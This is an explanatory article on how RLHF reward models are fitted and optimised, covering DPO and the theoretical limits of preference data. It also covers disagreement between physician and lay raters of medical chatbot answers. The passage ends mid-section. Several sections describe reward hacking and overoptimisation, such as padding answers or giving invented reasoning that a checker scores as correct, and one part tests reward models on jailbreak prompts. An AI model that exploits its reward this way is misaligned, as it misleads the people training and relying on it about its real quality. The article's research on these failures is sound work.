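# Reward hacking and bias in learned reward models for clinical and general language-model alignment

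## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or a suitable tone that a computer could maximise, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model further so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At this stage researchers call the language model the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

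In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward to train agents to play Atari games, and over the next five years researchers applied the method to summarising text and following instructions, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI presented the version that later accounts treat as standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

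### Sampling answers and collecting comparisons

A language model trained only on web text does not yet answer questions. When Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush's name, then gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for later training, and a frozen copy of it serves as the *reference policy*.

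Imitation alone is limited because good answers are expensive to write and many desirable qualities have no single correct example. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developers have the fine-tuned model answer the same prompt several times and ask raters to compare the answers.

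Lambert gives two answers to a question a patient might ask a medical chatbot, "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other has headings, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. A rater who prefers the long answer adds one record to the *preference data*, containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, which might have been the advice to see a clinician or the tidy layout. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, since the rater picks one even when all the answers are wrong.

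Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected their rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a single ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

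### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers remove the output layer that predicts the next word and install one that produces a single number. To fit that number to the raters' choices they need an assumption about how rewards and choices are related, and nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

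P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the long sleep answer has a reward of 2.0 and the short one a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1.0. Since σ(1.0) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, the model predicts that raters will choose the long answer about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, so the absolute level of a reward is one of several things that cannot be inferred from comparisons.

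Fitting means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and changes the network's weights to lower the average. With the rewards above, a rater who picks the long answer produces a loss of 0.31, and a rater who picks the short one produces a loss of 1.31 and a stronger correction. If 73% of raters pick the long answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is exactly 1.0. It follows that the size of a gap reflects how consistently people chose one answer over the other, which need not be how much better that answer is. A trivial advantage that every rater notices earns a wide gap.

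Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have.

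### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need a person to judge every answer. The policy writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The usual algorithm in the early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in any one step. The quantity it maximises has two terms:

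average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward term favours answers that the reward model scores highly. The second term is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers under the policy π has moved from that under the reference policy π_ref. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer to each prompt.

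This objective has an exact solution, which explains a good deal of what happens in practice:

optimal π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the probability that each answer had before training and multiplies it by an exponential in the reward. Z(x) only rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, nobody can compute it directly for a language model, and PPO approaches the solution step by step. The division by β inside the exponential is what makes β the control on optimisation pressure, as the two sleep answers show if the reference policy gives them equal probability:

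| β | Factor by which one extra point of reward multiplies the odds | Share of the long answer between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | practically 100% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split. At smaller values it turns a preference that about a quarter of raters did not share into a near-certainty. A small β also lets the policy produce text that is rare under the reference policy. If an odd answer is a million times less likely than the long sleep answer under the reference policy but scores one point more, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still gives it about 45 times less probability than the long answer. At β = 0.05 the odd answer is 485 times *more* likely, even though the reward model's preference data may contain nothing like it.

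Settings like these are used in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit and can tolerate more optimization pressure. But the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The factors in the table describe the optimum, and real training runs stop short of it, so a finished model may not have shifted that far.

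The procedure changes how people rate a model's answers. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3.

### Two shortcuts: best-of-N and DPO

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This avoids further training but requires N drafts for every reply. Increasing N, like lowering β in training, gives the reward model more influence over the output. If the reference policy produces some peculiar, high-scoring kind of answer once in a hundred attempts, that kind of answer will appear in about 4% of batches of four and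 63% of batches of a hundred, and it will be selected whenever it appears. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a larger N can increase the harm caused by a flawed reward model.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) omits the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues observed that one can solve the formula for the optimal policy for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference policy and the preference data:

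loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Training with the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the network is flexible enough, this leads to the same optimum that RLHF aims for. The policy now contains the reward implicitly, and any errors in the raters' choices are still in the data.

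### Noise, bias and hacking

People who discuss the failures of this pipeline often run together problems that arise at different points in it and call for different remedies.

If the same contractors compared the two sleep answers again on another day, some would choose differently, through inattention or because the choice was close. This variation is called *noise* in the labels. If one label in ten flips at random, the long answer's share of the choices falls from 73% to 68%, and the best-fitting gap between the rewards falls from 1.0 to 0.78. The long answer still gets the higher reward, and more comparisons will make the estimate more precise. Some disagreement is not noise, because raters differ in expertise and values as well as in care, as Liu and colleagues stress. When two groups of raters consistently want different things, averaging their labels produces a compromise that may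 suit neither.

A *bias* in the reward model is a systematic effect on the score from a feature that does not make the answer better, such as length. Liu and colleagues show how it can enter in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Fitting the reward is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers being compared. If raters lean towards longer answers regardless of content, the fitted weight on length is positive, so the reward is biased before any policy is trained. Ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would give a more precise estimate of that weight but would not remove the bias.

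Training maximises a *proxy reward*, the reward model's score, which stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the developers wanted. *Reward hacking* happens when training or selection raises the proxy reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, without a matching gain in true quality. This can happen even when the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, because it may still overrate a few strange kinds of answer that hardly appear among them. Optimisation then moves the policy towards those answers and away from the kinds used to test the reward model. Limited and noisy data also leave chance errors in the scores, and a search for the highest score tends to pick answers whose errors inflate their scores.

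Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome must be. Liu and colleagues require only that true quality does not rise in line with the proxy reward, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to cases in which optimisation lowers true quality. The wider definition is more useful because a policy that pads its answers needlessly has exploited the reward even if nobody is worse informed. The stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls is called *overoptimisation*.

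### Learned rewards, verifiable rewards and medical questions

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output. It can compare a sum with the known answer, or run code against its tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training on such a *verifiable reward* has become a major part of language-model development since late 2024. Lambert describes it as a stage alongside preference training, and the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined the two. Verifiable rewards don't have to be estimated from inconsistent raters, but successes may be so rare that the policy has little to learn from. A checker can also be hacked. Wang and colleagues point out that one that scores only the final result gives the same score to a valid deduction and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

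Medicine has both kinds of task. An examination question with an answer key is verifiable, and so is a drug dose that follows from a patient's weight. The sleep question is not verifiable, because it has no answer key and much of a reply's quality depends on its wording and the questions it includes. Developers sometimes blur this distinction. Liu and colleagues mention work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, marked medical answers as correct or incorrect. Each mark is a 1 or 0, but it is a form of AI feedback because it comes from another model's judgement.

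A medical system can use the pipeline described above for open questions with the same formulas. The prompts become patients' messages, and the raters may be physicians, patients or hired contractors. The true reward changes most, because it now includes the effect on somebody's health, which raters cannot observe while comparing two texts. Suppose that the patient who asks about sleep snores heavily and wakes exhausted because of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night. A warm, well-organised list of bedtime habits could easily win the comparison against a blunt reply that asks about snoring and urges an examination. The reward model would learn to score the list higher, and training with a small β would lead the policy to produce such lists routinely. Because the objective averages over all prompts, the policy could score higher overall while serving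 this patient worse.

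## What comparisons between answers cannot tell

The raters who preferred the list of bedtime habits misjudged what the patient with sleep apnoea needed. Better raters would have chosen the other answer, but even infallible raters making unlimited comparisons could not fully determine the reward, because a comparison records only which answer is better, not by how much.

### Shifts and gaps

Comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding any amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves every comparison unchanged. This does no harm in training, because the factor exp(b(x)/β) cancels in the formula for the optimal policy, but it makes scores on different prompts incomparable. For example, a reward of 7 for an answer about sleep and 4 for an answer about chest pain is no evidence that the first answer is better. Liu and colleagues therefore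 recommend either fixing a normalisation or interpreting a reward only through the differences and rankings it produces.

The sizes of the gaps between rewards are a more serious problem. Suppose raters always rank three answers to the sleep question the same way, with one that asks about snoring first, the list of habits second, and advice to take a sleeping pill every night last. Both rewards below agree with that ranking. The policies follow from the formula with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer the same probability.

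| Answer | Reward U | Policy under U | Reward V | Policy under V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about snoring | 2.0 | 59% | 2.0 | 96% |
| List of habits | 1.8 | 40% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Nightly sleeping pill | 0 | 1% | 0 | 2% |

Under U the patient receives the list two times in five, and under V almost never. Whether that matters depends on whether the list is nearly as good as the best answer or nearly as bad as the worst, and the ranking doesn't show which. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem on a single prompt, because it picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin.

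The Bradley–Terry model can recover the gap from how often raters choose each answer, provided that they are inconsistent in the way it assumes. They would then choose the first answer over the list 55% of the time under U and 86% under V. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice can both lose nearly every comparison, so the model gives them the same gap. They add that most datasets compare any given pair only once, which is not enough to show a frequency. A reward model pools similar pairs, which weakens the second objection but not the first.

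How much better one answer is than another matters most when a developer has to trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that differ on three prompts. Model A removes a critical medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100, and model B improves spelling and style on the other two, each worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no method can resolve this trade-off from *ordinal* data, which contain only the order of the answers. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter. Their preference data are then identical, so any training method returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two rewards rank all possible language models alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shift that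 depends only on the prompt. The multiple has to be the same for every prompt, and noiseless comparisons cannot guarantee that.

Such trades do seem to happen. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO training run, and although the average loss fell, 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of that could be ordinary overfitting, but a model that improves on most prompts while getting worse on others still favors some prompts over others, and nobody specified which should take priority.

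### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) find in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that there is no fixed limit on how far an algorithm that sometimes misses the best model can fall short of it.

Zhao and colleagues assume that a language model already has a set of m capabilities, which they call circuits, before *post-training*, the stages that follow training on web text. They also assume that post-training only changes which capability the model applies to which query. The model converts a query into an internal representation, then uses it to select a capability, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. They support this account with findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, that models learn to reason even from wrong examples of reasoning, and that reasoning behaviours are already present before post-training. Queries far outnumber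 representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike.

This arrangement resembles an election. The capabilities are the candidates, and each query is a voter whose ballot ranks them by how well they answer it. Queries with the same representation form a district and share a winner. Post-training draws the district boundaries, within the limits of what the model can learn to distinguish, and picks the winners. Having perfect preference data is like having every voter's complete ballot.

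Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters compare all pairs of alternatives equally often, the Bradley–Terry reward fitted in standard RLHF ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each rater's ballot. Zhao and colleagues use this result in a small example with three capabilities and three queries that the model cannot tell apart. The table shows one numerical version of their example.

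| Capability | Utility on query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Capability C is not the best choice on any single query, but it is the best choice overall because A and B each fail completely on at least one query and C does not. If the model could recognise query 3, it would use A on the first two queries and B on the third, for a total of 3, and would not need C. Because it can't, it needs a capability that is good enough on every query, which is C, but the Borda count selects A.

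Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose C's utility were only 0.1 on each query. All three ballots would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the right choice. A rule that elects C in the first case would also elect it in the second, losing 85% of the attainable utility.

In the example, choosing A loses only 13%. Theorem 3.3 of the paper shows how much worse things can get. For any pretrained model and any post-training algorithm, there is some utility function u for which

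(average utility of the best model that post-training could reach) / (average utility of the model that the algorithm returns) ≥ Ω(√m)

provided that queries greatly outnumber both capabilities and representations. Ω(√m) means at least some constant times √m. The algorithm may have unlimited noiseless comparisons, request them during training, and use any amount of computing power. The bound holds even if the utilities of the m capabilities add up to 1 on every query, so that no query counts for more than another in total.

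The proof sets the utilities last, after the algorithm has chosen its probabilities. Suppose a model has 100 capabilities and cannot distinguish its queries at all. The queries fall into ten equal groups. Those in group 1 rank capability 1 first, those in group 2 rank capability 2 first, and so on, with the other capabilities following in a fixed order. The algorithm uses these rankings to assign a probability to each capability. At least one of the ten favourites must get a probability of 10% or less; say it is capability 7. The proof then gives capability 7 a utility of almost 1 on the queries in group 7, where every other capability has a utility of almost 0. On all other queries, every capability has a utility of about 0.01, with differences just large enough to produce the rankings. The algorithm's model averages a utility of about 0.02 per query. A model that always used capability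 7 would average about 0.11, between five and six times as much. With m capabilities and √m groups, the same calculation gives a factor of roughly √m/2.

Zhao and colleagues show that a model cannot avoid this problem by learning to tell some queries apart and treating the groups differently. Some assignment of queries to groups mixes the groups almost evenly within every set of queries the model could learn to separate from the rest. The construction then works within each set separately.

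### Why careful reasoning may lose

Zhao and colleagues think this explains why RLHF made language models follow instructions, while the large gains in mathematical and coding ability came from training on verifiable rewards. Models trained on verifiable rewards often *backtrack*, which means they stop partway through a solution, recheck a step and try again. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google language model, classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers, and it labelled the great majority as serving no purpose. R1 apparently cannot predict when backtracking is necessary, so it does it routinely.

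Such a habit resembles capability C. Suppose a direct style solves eight of ten problems and a backtracking style solves all ten. A rater values each correct answer at 1 but deducts 0.05 from every backtracking answer because it is longer and harder to read. The rater will prefer the direct style on the eight problems that both solve and the backtracking style on the other two. The direct style therefore wins eight of the ten comparisons, although its total utility is 8 and that of backtracking is 9.5.

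Zhao and colleagues tested whether raters penalise backtracking. They took 50 questions from two collections of mathematics and reasoning problems and picked two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both when given the labelling instructions that Ouyang and colleagues had used for InstructGPT and when simply asked which answer was better.

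This is weak support for the larger claim. The test confirms that one simulated rater penalizes backtracking when both answers are correct. It included no human ratings and no pairs in which only the backtracking answer was correct, which are the comparisons backtracking would win. Real preference data also include pairs with one wrong answer. Whether training on such data would suppress backtracking depends on how often the direct style fails and how reliably raters notice.

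The argument applies to medicine more easily than the experiment does. A question about snoring is a small nuisance to most people who sleep badly but very valuable to the few with sleep apnoea. If the opening message doesn't reveal which patients have apnoea, always asking could be the best available policy and still lose most individual comparisons, even if raters judge each patient's case perfectly.

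### What the result depends on

Theorem 3.3 guarantees that, in the worst case, a bad utility function exists for every algorithm. The proof builds one by placing nearly all the value where the algorithm has put little probability. It does not show that real tasks look like this, so the theorem is compatible with the success of RLHF at instruction following and safety training. The election picture suggests why RLHF worked there. An answer that does what the user asked beats one that ignores the request on practically every prompt, so the same candidate wins in every district by any method of counting. Problems arise when different queries favour different strategies and the model cannot tell the queries apart.

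The argument depends on that inability. A model that could route every query separately would only need to know the best capability for each, and rankings contain that information. The assumption seems reasonable for backtracking, where even a strong model does not know beforehand which of its steps will be wrong. It is less obviously right for differences a model can read from the prompt, such as whether the user wants a poem or a diagnosis.

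The absence of noise also matters. If raters' choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the variation shows how much better one answer is than another, which perfectly consistent choices cannot show. Earlier theoretical work found on that basis that RLHF can reach the optimum. Zhao and colleagues reply that a developer would have to know exactly how the variation depends on utility, which is hard to verify, and that even this knowledge may not be enough. If raters choose each answer with a probability proportional to its utility, utilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce an 80:20 split, but so do utilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The data therefore cannot distinguish a query where much is at stake from one where little is. Under this kind of noise, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to m itself. This shows that noise does not solve the problem in general, but it does not show that the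 standard assumption is badly wrong for ordinary chatbot comparisons.

Coarser judgements would help on some tasks. If every answer either succeeds or fails and raters may declare a tie, every strict preference reflects the same gap, between a success and a failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to declare ties unless one answer is significantly better, though they expect this to work only where a rough notion of success is enough. Verifiable rewards share this advantage, since a 1 means the same thing on every problem.

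The most general remedy is to collect some *cardinal* feedback, meaning numbers whose size is meaningful. One theoretical result is encouraging. With m candidates, a voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting keeps the loss below a constant factor, however large m is, if each voter reports a number of utilities that grows only as the square of log m. This result applies to ordinary elections without districts and assumes the reported numbers are accurate.

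Whitfill and Slocum tried to get usable numbers from people by asking how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five raters supplied more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that each took 6–10% longer than a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum then modified DPO to fit the amounts instead of the choices. In their most direct test, raters also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

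In full training runs, the modified method picked the preferred answer about as often as DPO did (51.6% against 51.1%), but did about four points better when each comparison was weighted by the stated amount. It did worse on comparisons that depended on style. One would expect these results if the amounts shifted training towards what raters cared about. However, the raters never paid the amounts they stated, and the ordinary method's 83% suggests that the ranking of the answers often contains enough information already.

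### Raters who disagree for unrecorded reasons

So far every ballot has come from a query, and the raters could all have agreed. A second loss occurs when raters want different things and the data do not record who wanted what. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing mood.

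The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1, while for the other 20% its utility is +20. The average utility is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of users vote against it, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward 1.39 points lower for answers that mention it. If the utility for the poorer students were +2,000, the data and the reward would be the same.

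Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary inattention may roughly meet this condition. Opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they vary far more than opinions about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities in general, however much data it has. Because the fitted reward follows the Borda count, raters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of that rule.

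Average utility is itself a debatable target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system which gives full weight to extreme preferences may end up serving a small group with dangerous ones. For those who accept the target, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far pooled comparisons can miss it. They assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1, and chooses the better of two answers with probability σ(k × difference in utility). The number k says how sharply choices respond to utility. If each rater supplies one comparison, then for every method there are populations in which the best answer's average utility exceeds what the method achieves by a factor arbitrarily close to

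(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and approaches k/2 as k grows.

In the population behind this bound, a small minority get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everybody else gets a tiny utility from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. With k = 5, a utility gap of 1 raises a rater's probability of choosing the better answer by 0.49, from 0.5 to 0.993. Tiny gaps raise it at a rate of 1.25 per unit of utility, because the logistic curve is steepest where the gap is zero. Faint preferences therefore count about 2.5 times as much per unit as strong ones. If the minority is just large enough, every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, even though the special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of each of the others.

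RLHF can do much worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its loss grows exponentially with k. One popular answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, so the reward model fits that answer well but ranks two less common answers in the wrong order. The reference policy hardly ever produces the popular answer, and the limit on KL divergence keeps the trained policy from moving to it, which leaves only the two misranked answers to choose between. An alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Its loss never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. RLHF's exponential loss requires the compared answers to be very different from those the reference policy usually produces. Comparing answers sampled from that policy, as in the standard pipeline, may be safer, but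 Gölz and colleagues do not resolve that case.

If one rater compared the same answers many times, the choices would reveal that rater's utilities up to a constant. Keeping track of who made each choice is therefore worth something, but often the reason for a disagreement was never written down at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case where it happened to be known. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with others that they made for harmlessness. Within each half there is room for more hidden context, since the company let its workers interpret the two words as they saw fit, a policy that Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*

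Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness half of the data, the harmlessness half, and both together. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, wide where the data conflict, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The better of two versions scored the harmful answer higher for 13% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

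Ranking answers by the bottom of their score range works here because the disputed answers were harmful. But it lowers the rank of any disputed answer, including one about the Pell Grant. A reward model that ranked answers this way would mark down information that poorer students needed, because the lowest scores would come from users who had no use for it.

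## Physicians, patients and lay users as raters of medical answers

Most public preference data come from ordinary users, who may not be the right people to judge medical answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians relabel existing comparisons. The researchers pooled 103,575 prompts with paired answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, picked out the 7,034 medical prompts, and three physicians independently labelled each pair of answers.

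All three physicians chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Their labels matched the original labels only 60–64% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, but careless rating could also produce it. Suppose every pair had one better answer and each physician picked it 82% of the time. Two physicians would then agree on 70% of pairs. If users picked it 69% of the time, they would agree with a physician on 62% of pairs, even though both groups had the same preferences. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what kinds of answer each group favoured, and Lyu and colleagues report only the overall rates.

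### What each group notices

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them higher on accuracy and completeness. Ten people with an average age of 25 are a poor sample of patients, but it is unsurprising that someone without medical training would overlook a missing warning.

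In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated a language model's replies to questions about weight-loss surgery higher than physicians' replies for completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2). They found the physicians' replies too short (2.4 on a scale where 3 was ideal) and the model's a little too long (3.4). *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that physicians' answers scored 5.0 among experts but between 2.1 and 2.5 among patients. The expert scores don't vary at all, which suggests that 5.0 was a fixed reference point rather than a measurement.

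Physicians, like patients, seem to reward an answer's manner as well as its substance. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, reports that chatbots' replies were rated about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' replies, and the advantage appears whether the raters are patients, clinicians or third parties. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a version of Chatbot Arena in which clinicians ask their own questions and vote on the replies. The clinicians gave reasons for only 153 of their 1,571 votes. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

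The clinicians' preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had no clear effect once Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and for which model had written the answer, but bold text was still associated with a higher chance of winning. Detailed answers may be clinically better, but the votes measure clinicians' preferences rather than accuracy, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive but wrong answer could win.

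Patients and physicians can also agree about which system is best. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. This agreement offers limited reassurance for reward modelling, because a reward model learns from judgements of single answers, and two groups can rank systems alike while disagreeing about many of the individual answers.

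### Why physicians disagree with one another

Physicians disagreed on nearly half of the ClinAlign pairs. The largest set of repeated medical judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing language models. Physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion.

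The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree in only 35% of cases, so the 22.5% is less impressive than it looks.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the yes-or-no judgements came from each source. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and the ordinary difference between answers that meet a criterion and answers that fail it, because their model has no separate term for the case. Almost every case had two graders, so the disagreement rate allows a rough split of this remainder. About 60 of the 82 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and the rest come from differences between cases.

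Most of the obvious explanations accounted for little of the disagreement between physicians. Leaving out the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two of 26 medical specialties differed reliably. Which criterion was being graded affected whether an answer passed, but it explained only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Graders disagreed more often when information was missing, but hardly more often when only the medical question was unsettled. For part of the data, other physicians had recorded whether a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and whether the medical question itself was unsettled. The graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where someone could have supplied the missing information, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

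Two physicians can disagree about an answer without either making a medical error if they imagine different patients. When a patient asks how to sleep better, one physician might imagine a student who drinks coffee at night and approve a list of sleep habits. Another might imagine someone with sleep apnoea and reject the same list because it doesn't ask about snoring. A developer could remove some of this disagreement by giving raters more detail about the patient, but a deployed model would still receive only the short question.

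The uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be measured with HealthBench because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reread a slide with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

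### What a majority vote does to the reward

Lyu and colleagues took the majority of the three physicians' labels as the clinical consensus, so a two-to-one vote counted as much as a unanimous one. The physicians split two to one on 44.8% of the pairs.

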